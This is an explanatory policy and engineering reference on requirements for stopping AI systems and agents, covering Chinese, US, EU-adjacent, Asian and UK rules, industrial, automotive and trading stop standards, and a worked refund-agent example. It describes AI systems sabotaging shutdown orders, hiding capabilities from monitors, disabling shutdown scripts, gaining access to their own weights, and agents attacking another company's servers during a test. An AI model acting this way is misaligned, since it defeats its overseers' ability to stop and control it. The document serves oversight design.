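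The draft on interaction covers how agents work with one another and with external tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that TC260 opened the draft for comment on 29 July and closed the consultation two weeks later.

Interaction between agents is a weak point for any off-switch. Suppose the refund agent asks a courier's agent to collect a returned parcel, and the courier's agent confirms the collection by requesting a refund. If the shop stops only its own agent, the courier's agent may keep sending requests, which will be waiting when the refund agent restarts. The two companies need to agree in advance whether stopping one agent also cancels the other's tasks.

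A stop order sent between agents also needs protection. The Mondaq commentary warns that attackers can forge, replay or block messages between agents that don't verify each other's identity. An attacker could shut down a working service with a forged stop order, or keep a faulty agent running by blocking a real one. Cutting off the agent's permissions at the payment service avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on a message reaching the agent.

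### The mandatory standard on agents

A planned mandatory standard could make these recommendations binding. 国家标准委 (2026), the national standards administration, added *Basic security requirements for agent applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求) to its programme in a notice of 27 June 2026. The Cyberspace Administration is responsible for the standard, and TC260 is to prepare it. The drafters are China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

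The notice allows 18 months for the agent standard, the longest period for any of its 29 standards, so it should be ready around the end of December 2027. The administration told all drafters to keep to their schedules, but the agent standard is new, while most of the others revise existing ones. As of early October 2026, TC260 doesn't appear to have published a draft.

In July, Xinhuanet carried a telecommunications newspaper's report that the standard will turn broad safety limits into technical requirements that companies can implement and testers can check. It is to serve as a basis for supervision, market access and technical evaluation. To meet that aim, the drafters would have to go beyond clause 6.5(d) by defining the incident that calls for a shutdown, removing the ambiguity between a shutdown and a backup, and adding a test. They would also need a way to set time limits for agents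 as different as a travel assistant and a securities trader, perhaps by requiring each company to declare a limit and prove that its agent meets it.

The standard will cover agent products and services offered to the public. The refund agent would probably fall within it because it deals with the shop's customers. An agent that pays suppliers from inside a company's finance department might not, although it could move far more money before anyone stopped it. The company would still depend on the practice guides and whatever off-switch it chose to build for that agent.

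## What the United States and other countries require, and how the rules compare

No federal law in the United States requires an AI developer to be able to switch off its systems. Congress has not agreed on a framework for AI, so state laws and general statutes apply, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government has sometimes had to improvise, as when the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking capabilities, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

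The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the government a dedicated power for the largest AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It was still before the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new House, where Lieu will hold the Democrats' fourth-highest post.

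### Which companies the bill covers

A company has to meet three conditions to fall under the bill:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

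The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It exempts companies that provide such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The online shop with the refund agent would be far below the revenue threshold, so any duty would fall on the company that supplies its model. Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, thinks the bill is aimed at developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them. She expects few companies to reach the threshold.

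These limits could change without another vote in Congress. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. It would have to consider national security, the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do and how companies release their models.

### What companies would have to be able to do

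The bill's other 90-day period is the time DHS would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain a shutdown capability. The bill doesn't say when companies must have that capability, so the rule would have to set the date.

The table shows which steps the rule must include and which DHS only has to consider. The last column applies each step to the model behind the refund agent.

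| Step | Place in the bill | Effect on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling the model's speed, user access or computing power | DHS must consider it | Decisions slow down and complaints queue |
| Disabling one capability | DHS must consider it | The agent might lose its ability to use tools |
| Suspending access for a particular account, user or pattern of use | Required | The agent loses its model only if the shop is among those suspended |
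| Stopping inference, the process by which the model produces outputs | Required | No new decisions from this model |
| Ending user access | Required | The same, even if the model still runs for its developer |
| Shutting down the technology | Required | No new decisions from this model |
| Moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version | DHS must consider it | The agent keeps working on another model |

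The bill is weaker on throttling than its sponsors suggest. Lieu's press release lists throttling among the abilities developers would have to maintain, and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* also describes reducing computing power as a requirement. But under the bill, DHS could consider throttling and decide not to require it. DHS could also suspend or shut down a system without having any milder measure available for the model as a whole.

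The bill defines neither "suspend" nor "shut down", so it's unclear what shutting down a model involves beyond stopping inference. DHS would have to publish voluntary standards on shutting down covered systems, but not until 180 days after enactment. Companies could therefore face a binding rule three months before they get any guidance on how to meet it.

### Who could order a stop, and when

A company could use its shutdown capability at any time. The secretary of homeland security could also order the company to act, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out. The department would not get its own switch or direct access to the company's servers, Anadolu notes.

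The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. Any of four events would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
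- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. None of these has to harm anyone, unlike the loss-of-control incidents in California's SB 53. The bill's definition also applies even if people manage to stop the system. A model that briefly pursued an unintended goal before its developer halted it would qualify, although the developer would have kept control under the four conditions used earlier in this reference.

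It is hard to judge from a log whether an agent was pursuing a goal. If a faulty update makes an agent approve every request, one official could call that an ordinary error and another could call it an unintended goal. It is much easier to verify that a monitoring script was disabled.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The bill requires these steps "as soon as practicable" but sets no time limit for the stop itself. DHS would then have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review.

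This check comes after the emergency, and the bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown capability beforehand, although DHS might try to add a test by rule. A separate clause could discourage testing. Under it, noncompliance caused by a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause would give a company that never tested its switch 30 days to fix a defect it first discovered during an emergency.

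Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. The maximum penalty for breaking the rules would be $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so either maximum fine would exceed that revenue. But a company earning $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, and might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting down. DHS could also refer a violation to the attorney general, who could seek a court order.

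### The risk of abuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says a government-mandated switch over communications technology would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abused it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also raises concerns about free speech. According to the article, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because critics feared that central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

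The sponsors answer this worry by pointing to the graduated response, which Lieu's office says is meant to match the government's tools to the severity of the incident. The secretary would also have to report every order to Congress, and the company could challenge the order.

These safeguards are useful, but most apply only after the order is issued. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. If DHS did not answer, that would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during this process. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the bill does not suspend the order while the court decides. An unjustified shutdown could therefore last several days before anyone outside the executive branch ruled on it.

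The AI Emergency Button Act, from the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, avoids this problem by letting the company decide whether to stop. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill in the Senate in September. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He wanted a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. A bill with the same name followed in the House on 24 September.

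Kennedy's approach gives officials less power to abuse, but it depends on a company being willing to stop a product that earns it money. Lieu's bill covers companies that refuse. Paul's objection is also weaker against Lieu's bill, because few makers of prescription software would meet its thresholds.

### Harm to services that depend on the model

Prescription software could still stop working if DHS shut down the model behind it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing a model could disrupt companies' workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are especially exposed, because many are likely to rely on the same few models.

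The bill addresses this risk only in part. When writing the rule, DHS would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and measures such as moving to a backup. A company under an order would have to tell users how the order might affect them. But a notice sent as the model goes offline is little help to a hospital that has no other way to schedule operations. The bill neither requires the hospital to have a fallback nor gives it time to switch to one.

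Sponsors and supporters argue that a reliable off-switch would help the industry overall. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Lieu compares the bill to crash tests for cars and denies that it would slow model development. Developers would not need permission to train or release a model. But Bhargava expects a shutdown capability to be costly and difficult to build, particularly for existing systems. Thierer worries that companies would treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety.

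### What the bill would miss

Thierer points out that the bill would not apply to foreign systems outside US law. Lieu concedes that the current version also doesn't cover models whose weights anyone can download.

The bill may not cover the incident its sponsors cite most often, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes structured testing and concerns systems offered to others. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the attack, but the text Lieu posted is timestamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably did not have it in mind.

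A company that already sells one large model might also be covered for an unreleased one, because the bill's condition about offering technology to others applies to the company rather than to each model, and its definition of covered technology depends only on computing cost. The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle to coverage. One could argue that the test ended when agents attacked another company's servers, because they had left the controlled environment that red-teaming requires. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

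Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill is fairly clear about who could order a shutdown but much less clear about what a shutdown includes, and its exclusion for testing leaves doubt about when DHS could order one.

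The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would reach further into development. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could apply before a release, but it covers the company's work, and a company that suspended a project would still need a technical way to halt any agents already running.

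### California's vetoed shutdown rule and later state laws

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, two years before Lieu's bill. SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, and stopping the model and all its derivatives where the developer controls them. This is a better basis for a test than the undefined "shut down" in Lieu's bill, because a tester can list the training runs and model copies and check each one. The definition would also have covered an unreleased model inside the company. Like Lieu's bill, however, SB 1047 gave no exact time limit for the shutdown, only the word "promptly".

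Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The same criticism applies to Lieu's $100 million threshold. A cheap model controlling hospital equipment could do more immediate harm than an expensive one that helps people write emails. But a regulator can check a developer's computing costs more easily than every use its customers find for a model.

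California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 rely on reporting and audits instead. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter usual reporting period of 72 hours.

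A report that a model ignored a shutdown command helps a regulator learn from the failure but doesn't ensure that the next command will work. A developer's safety framework may do more, because SB 53 lets California penalise developers that don't follow their own frameworks. The obligation to be able to stop a model applies only if the developer promises this in its framework, much as a recommended Chinese standard binds a company that publicly claims to follow it.

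Congress may also limit what states can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Shutdown capability isn't on that list, so a state could arguably still require it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite by Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, that would displace only weaker state rules. By late November, she had published a summary of the rewrite but not its text.

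### NIST's guidance on deactivating systems

NIST, the federal standards institute, addresses shutdown in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. To meet outcome Manage 2.4, an organisation needs mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. It must also assign responsibility for doing so and make sure people understand that responsibility.

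Under Manage 2.4, an employee might supersede the refund agent by taking over its decisions, disengage it by disconnecting it from the payment service, or deactivate it altogether. The provision applies when a system departs from its intended use, even if no one is hurt, so it suits the shop, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover.

NIST's accompanying playbook suggests reviewing the thresholds for deactivation, planning backup systems and working out what else will be affected when a system goes offline. Its 2024 profile for generative AI also recommends setting specific criteria for deactivation, based on how much risk the organisation accepts. A company that followed this advice would have written most of its shutdown plan, but it would still have to choose the threshold figures and design the shutdown test.

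In 2026 NIST began a separate initiative on standards for AI agents, focused on security, identity and how agents work together. Identity matters for stopping an agent because a company must be able to tell its agents apart to withdraw permissions from the right one. The initiative does not appear to have produced a shutdown requirement yet.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 15 September, would give NIST a clearer task. WLRN reports that NIST would develop ways to discover and control agents, including guidance on tracking them, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Such guidance would help address the first two conditions of an operational loss of control, which are that an agent leaves its scope and that nobody notices in time. A company would still need to make sure the stop worked.

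### Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Singapore addresses stopping most directly of the three. In January 2026 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, issued a voluntary framework for agentic AI. In it, IMDA advises organisations to plan how they will take a malfunctioning agent offline and limit the damage it can do, for example by running it in an environment with restricted access to networks and data. A cap on daily refunds would limit the damage from the refund agent even if the stop failed. The organisation has to set the cap and decide what counts as a malfunction.

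South Korea's AI Basic Act has been binding since 22 January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare and hiring, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it, but the Act does not specify that those people must be able to stop the system. Developers of the largest models have separate duties to assess risks and respond to safety incidents. The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but this power applies only when the Act has been breached and does not give the company's own staff a way to halt the system.

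The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and has no clause on shutdown. It recommends that developers and operators build in capabilities for human oversight, but if they rely on that oversight to control a risk, they "shall design, develop, verify and maintain" technical measures for it. So if the shop's risk assessment relies on a manager stopping the refund agent, the shop has to verify that she has a technical means of doing so. If the assessment relies on a spending cap instead, this clause does not require a stop function.

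Developers and operators must also create, test and maintain incident management and recovery plans, and the code recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. Testing the incident plan would be a good time to try the off-switch, though a company could choose a scenario that doesn't involve it.

The UK wrote the code partly as the basis for an international standard from ETSI. ETSI has since published that standard as EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles. It brings the security measures to a wider audience but does not add a shutdown test.

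### The rules side by side

The table compares each jurisdiction's main text on stopping AI systems. The United States has two rows because Lieu's bill and NIST's framework apply to different organisations.

| Text | Binding? | Model or application | Trigger | What must stop | Who may stop it | Time limit for the stop | Named test of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Yes, for most high-risk uses from December 2027 | High-risk application | Overseer's judgement; the deployer must suspend use if it may endanger health, safety or rights | The system, in a safe state | Overseers whom the deployer assigns | None | None; the provider tests against its own metrics |
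| Germany: Fraunhofer's catalogue | No | Application | Scenarios the developer writes, including rights violations | Single functions or the whole application | People the developer names in its plan | None | Tests of fail-safe functions, but not under autonomy and control |
| China: TC260's January 2026 draft | No | Application | "Major" security incident | The product or service, unless the operator switches to a backup | The operator; no role named | None; "promptly" | None |
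| US: AI Kill Switch Act | Not yet law | Very large AI systems, mainly models | Covered incident, for a government order | Inference, user access or the whole system | The company, on its own decision or on DHS's order | None | None beforehand; DHS checks after an order |
| US: NIST's framework | No | Any AI system | Results inconsistent with intended use | The system, or its role in a task | People the organisation assigns | None | None |
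| Singapore: agentic AI framework | No | Agent | Malfunction | The agent | The organisation using it | None | None |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Yes | High-impact application; separate duties for the largest models | None for a stop function | Not specified | Supervisors, but with no stated power to stop; the ministry can order an end to violations | None | None |
| UK: UK government code and ETSI standard | No | AI system, including its model | None for a stop | Not specified | Not specified | None | Incident plan, but no stop test |

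The same event can require a company to stop an AI system in one place but not in another. Once the European duties apply, the employer whose hiring agent invites far fewer women than men would have to suspend the agent if it had reason to think that using it might violate candidates' rights. Under the Chinese draft, the employer would first have to decide whether discrimination is a "major" security incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the employer, and biased scoring alone would probably not justify an order against the model's developer. An employer that wants one procedure for all its offices should therefore include rights violations among its triggers rather than rely on a list of security incidents.

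The duties also fall on different parts of the supply chain. European, German and Chinese texts mostly cover applications, while Lieu's bill mainly covers companies with very large models. A developer of such a model that also sells a hiring agent in Europe would need two shutdown mechanisms, one for the model and one for the agent. The developer could comply with either the US bill or the EU's Code of Practice without giving the employer that buys the agent any control. Some companies already use their contracts to ask AI vendors for a way to stop the system, according to TechTarget. An employer with offices in several countries could use the same clause everywhere, including where no law requires it.

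If Lieu's bill passes, a US order could also cut off a foreign company's access to a model. If DHS told a US developer to stop inference worldwide, a hospital in Munich that used the model would lose its scheduling application at the same moment as one in Chicago. The Munich hospital might have a well-designed stop button and staff recruited to take over after a planned shutdown, but it would not have initiated this one. Its shutdown plan therefore needs a fallback that works without warning and does not depend on the same model.

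## Specifying what must stop and in what state

The AI Act calls for a halt in a "safe state" and the AI Kill Switch Act calls for a shutdown, but neither defines its term. Engineers of industrial machines, automated cars and trading systems faced the same problem earlier, and their rules specify more exactly what has to stop and what state it should end up in.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by when the machine loses power. IEC amended the current sixth edition, *Safety of machinery* (2016), in 2021. The last column of the table is an analogy, since IEC wrote the categories for machines with motors.

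| Category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its motors lose power at once, and it runs down uncontrolled | The agent loses its access to tools and payments at once, whatever it is doing |
| 1 | It brakes under power, then loses power once it has stopped | The agent finishes or undoes its current step, then loses its access |
| 2 | It brakes under power and keeps the power afterwards | The agent pauses but keeps its access |

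Category 0 is the simplest, but it does not bring a machine to rest immediately. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the danger zone while the machine coasts down. Similarly, payments already in an agent's queue may still go out after the agent is stopped. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* reports that NFPA 79, an American standard for industrial machines, defines category 0 in the same way and requires a reset to the initial state afterwards. An agent stopped this way should also restart from its initial state rather than resume partway through a refund.

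A category 1 stop depends on the control system to brake properly. The IRC5 robot controller stops the robot with its servo motors and removes power after about one second, according to *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page of its manual. A short fixed delay would suit agents too. An agent could have five seconds to complete its current step and then lose its access, whether or not it has reported finishing. Without such a limit, a faulty agent could postpone its own stop by never finishing.

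*Stop Category* by wenglor restricts Category 2 to changes of operating mode and rules it out when there is danger. Many "pause" buttons in software work like a Category 2 stop, because the paused program keeps its passwords and permissions, and a fault or stray instruction could restart it. A pause is useful while someone checks a suspicious figure, but an emergency-stop requirement should exclude it.

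### What an emergency stop has to do

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets rules for emergency stops. The designer chooses between stop categories 0 and 1 through a risk assessment. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function without impairing protective ones, such as the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand. Until then, no start command may take effect on the operations it stopped, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

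An automatic restart would break these rules, as it would break the requirements for the stop function in Fraunhofer's catalogue. In large applications, the scheduler that restarts a program may also start new copies when demand rises, so the stop has to apply to copies started later. A queue can have the same effect as an automatic restart if it releases all the work that built up during the stop once the system is reset.

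The most demanding rule, clause 4.1.1.6, requires the designer to ensure that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". In the earlier example of a successful stop, the manager needed 50 seconds to decide. She might need much longer if she had to work out which customers would lose their refunds. Under ISO's rule, the designer must consider those effects instead and make the stop harmless enough for anyone authorised to use it at the first sign of danger.

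By default, each emergency stop covers the whole machine. ISO allows smaller areas, called spans of control, when stopping all linked machinery could create new hazards or needlessly disrupt production. The spans may overlap, but people must be able to recognise each one. The equivalent for AI applications is a label showing staff whether a button stops one agent or all of them.

ISO also allows an emergency stop only as an addition to other safeguards. A refund agent with a stop button would therefore still need limits on how much it can pay and to whom. The standard excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and some AI applications may belong in that group. For example, switching off software that warns nurses when a patient's heart is failing could be more dangerous than leaving a minor fault in place.

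The EU's Machinery Directive requires emergency stop devices on most machinery, according to the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)*. Machine builders who follow the European edition of ISO 13850 can claim a presumption of conformity with that requirement once the Official Journal has cited the standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) repeals the directive, and ISO began a periodic review of ISO 13850 in October 2025.

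### When cutting power is dangerous

A car on a motorway cannot safely use a category 0 stop. If an automated driving system lost all power at 100 km/h, nothing would steer the car, and it could drift into the next lane. Regulators therefore rely on a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the system brings the car to a stop in the least dangerous way still available.

UN Regulation No 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets out how the system stops the car. The system first signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't, it begins a stopping manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the signal, although it may begin immediately after a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, generally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 100 km/h takes about seven seconds and nearly 100 metres.

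Even then the car may be standing in a traffic lane, so engineers call the result a minimal risk condition rather than a safe one. Similarly, an agent that schedules hospital operations could leave two patients booked into one operating theatre at the same time if it stops halfway through swapping their appointments. Its specification should require it to complete or undo the swap, and should describe the timetable staff will find afterwards.

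A minimal risk manoeuvre depends on working steering and brakes and on software that can still control them. That is reasonable if the driver is inattentive or a sensor has failed. But if the agent's own decisions are at fault, it should not be in charge of the final steps. A small separate program with fixed rules could undo the exchange instead.

### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Trading is the closest precedent for an agent that handles money. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at any or all trading venues. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which person or desk is responsible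 for each order.

This duty covers orders, and cancelling them does not necessarily stop the algorithm that sent them. Article 5 partly addresses this by requiring firms to develop and test their systems so that they can switch off an algorithm, where necessary, in stressed markets. If a firm only cancelled its orders, the algorithm could send new ones a second later. Switching off the algorithm alone would leave existing orders open. A refund agent needs both functions too, though neither would reverse a completed trade or a refund that had already reached a customer.

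ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU securities regulator's answer to a question from firms, explains that they don't have to connect all their systems to one button. A firm may combine switches with written procedures, as long as a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. ESMA also recommends gradual procedures for firms that have one top-level button, because withdrawing everything at once could disturb the market.

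Choosing a subset takes time, however. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a page built for these rules, where users can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm. They must then confirm the request, and CQG tells them to review the criteria carefully. The page is useful for removing one faulty algorithm from a busy trading floor, but it conflicts with ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the effects before pressing the button. An application can offer both a button that stops everything and a separate page for narrower stops.

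The regulation has two further safeguards that the AI rules mostly lack. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. Every year, the firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Even this regulation doesn't put a figure on "immediately", so each firm has to decide how many seconds to allow.

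Exchanges have their own kill function as a backup. Under Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a trading venue can cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for example when the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them itself. A retailer could ask its payment service for the same help.

### States, control points and transfers

The rules for machines, cars and trading each cover one kind of system. In April 2024, ISO and IEC published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200), a voluntary technical specification that supplies a vocabulary for AI in general.

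An AI system is controllable under TS 8200 if it meets two conditions. It must show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act on it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change its state. The controller may be an authorised person or another system, so an automatic spending limit could count as a controller. A refund agent with a working off-switch would fail the first condition if staff could not see whether it was still issuing refunds.

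A state is a stage of the system's operation. ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, be observable through logs or similar means, and be reachable through defined operations. "Stopped" is often not observable, because the word on a screen may describe only the program behind it. ISO/IEC also class every uncertain state as unsafe. If nobody knows whether the last 50 payments have gone out, the agent is not in a safe state, even if it has stopped.

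TS 8200 distinguishes between a system working as intended and a system being in a safe state. It gives the example of a system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the borrower will not repay. The system has failed, but the failure does not by itself make its state unsafe. An agent can also be in an unsafe state while doing exactly what its specification requires.

The definition of a safe state is less helpful. It requires that there be no unwanted consequences or loss of control, now or later, but almost every stop has some unwanted consequence, such as a customer waiting longer for a refund. The specification therefore has to list the consequences that the organisation accepts. The term "out of control state" is also narrower than it sounds. It covers an unsafe system that cannot listen for or carry out feasible instructions, for example because its connection has failed.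 It is debatable whether the term covers a model that receives a stop order and disables the shutdown script.

According to ISO/IEC, if a transition from one state to another fails, the system can return to its original state and either try again or stay there. That is sensible for most transitions but dangerous for a stop, because the system would still be running. A stop requirement should specify a stronger measure to follow a failed attempt, such as withdrawing the agent's permissions from outside.

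ISO/IEC define a control point as a place where a controller can act on the system, such as a software function or a physical switch. The span of control is the set of control points available for a particular purpose. The span of control for stopping refunds might include the command that halts the agent and the setting that lets it order payments.

In a transfer of control, one side releases these control points and the other takes them over, but the transfer does not itself apply any control. An employee who takes over the refund agent can now stop it but has not yet done so. TC260's draft lists "one-button takeover" among the measures to plan, so a company following it still has to specify what happens to the running refunds after somebody presses the button.

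Control also has a cost, which ISO/IEC define as the resources spent, such as time and energy, plus the effects on the surroundings. Taking over the refund agent takes staff hours and delays customers. Uncertainty can arise on both sides of a transfer. For example, the employee may not know which refunds are half finished. ISO/IEC advise designers to reduce this uncertainty, and one way would be to have a list of open cases ready at takeover.

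### Fail-safe design and access to the texts

People may be unable to give a stop order because the network is down or the control screen has crashed. IEEE 7009-2024, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses the wider problem of designing autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to fail safely. Its stated scope covers methods for developing fail-safe mechanisms, and procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong.

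One common fail-safe technique is a permission that expires. The refund agent might receive permission to order payments for 30 seconds at a time, with a separate program renewing it as long as all is well. If that program or the network fails, the permission expires and refunds stop without anyone pressing a button. The disadvantage is that network faults can interrupt the service.

A company that wants to cite these texts in a contract will have to buy some of them.

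| Text | Free to read | Only in the paid text |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60204-1 | The list of contents | Clause 9.2.2 on stop categories, although manufacturers such as JVL reproduce its definitions in their manuals |
| ISO 13850 | The definitions, the general rules in clause 4.1.1 and the beginning of the rules on span of control | The detailed rules on stop categories, resetting and the design of the button |
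| UN Regulation No 157 | All of it | Nothing |
| EU trading regulations and ESMA's answer | All of them | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | The definitions, the overview of states and transitions, and the beginning of clause 6 | Most of the clauses on transfer and cost, the levels of controllability and the tests; ISO/IEC charge 159 Swiss francs |
| IEEE 7009 | Its scope and purpose | The methods, though IEEE offers some related standards free of charge, so it is worth checking first |

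### The refund agent in detail

Nobody can write a stop requirement for the refund agent without a fuller description of it. From here on, the agent belongs to a large retailer and runs as 40 instances, which are identical copies working in parallel. Each instance makes 2 payments a minute, averaging €25, so together they make 80 payments worth €2,000 every minute. (All figures for the agent remain invented.) The earlier alarm limit was €5,000 in ten minutes. Normal business would now exceed that after two and a half minutes, so the retailer needs a new limit.

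Each instance takes a complaint from a shared list, decides on it and marks it as refunded. It then sends an order to an outside payment service, which queues orders until it pays them. All the instances use the same model and a shared memory containing the refund policy and notes on past cases. A scheduler replaces any instance that stops.

### Five choices for the specification

The retailer first has to decide how much to stop. Blocking one payment is enough if a customer has typed the wrong account number. If a long conversation has caused one instance to make errors, staff can stop that instance while the other 39 continue to serve customers. But stopping one instance halts only 2.5% of payments, and a fault in the model or the shared memory will affect every instance. Recovering from a stop of the whole service takes longer, but the stop requires no diagnosis. The emergency stop should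 therefore cover everything, as ISO's default does, with narrower stops available for faults that staff already understand.

Pausing keeps each instance in the computer's memory, so the service can resume within seconds after a false alarm. Terminating the instances loses their unfinished work but removes any program that might start again by itself. A third option is to revoke the instances' permission to order payments, then terminate them. This stops the payments without waiting for 40 programs to close, and gives each instance a few seconds to save its records.

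Unfinished work is harder to deal with. An instance marks the complaint as refunded before it orders the payment, so a stop between the two steps would leave a customer with a message about money that never arrives. The remedy is what ISO/IEC calls an "atomic operation", which the system performs either completely or not at all. If an instance cannot order the payment, the complaint has to go back to "unpaid".

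Finishing the queue would pay customers who are mostly probably owed their refunds, but the queue may also be full of the faulty refunds that prompted the stop. At the normal rate, 200 waiting orders would clear in two and a half minutes. Cancelling the orders prevents faulty refunds from going out but forces staff to enter the valid ones again. Holding the orders is better if the payment service allows it, because staff can release valid refunds later but may be unable to recover money sent to a fraudster.

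Investigators will want the agent's memory unchanged, since it may contain the cause of the fault. But if an attacker has planted a false refund policy there, a restarted agent would read it again. Wiping the memory would remove the false policy, but it would also delete the evidence and possibly customers' case notes. The retailer can instead save a copy that nobody can change and restart the agent from an older version of the memory that someone has checked.

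The last choice is the fallback, the person or system that takes over. Staff could do it, but if each refund takes a person three minutes, replacing the agent at full load would require 240 people. A team of 12 could handle 4 refunds a minute, or 5% of the normal volume. A simple program with fixed rules could pay small refunds for parcels that the warehouse has already received, although it would need its own limits. A second AI model could handle nearly everything, but it might repeat the fault if it reads the same memory. Refunds can usually wait a day, so the retailer decides to have the team of 12 handle urgent cases and to send everyone else a message. A hospital could not make the same choice for an application that schedules operations.

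### Writing a requirement that can fail

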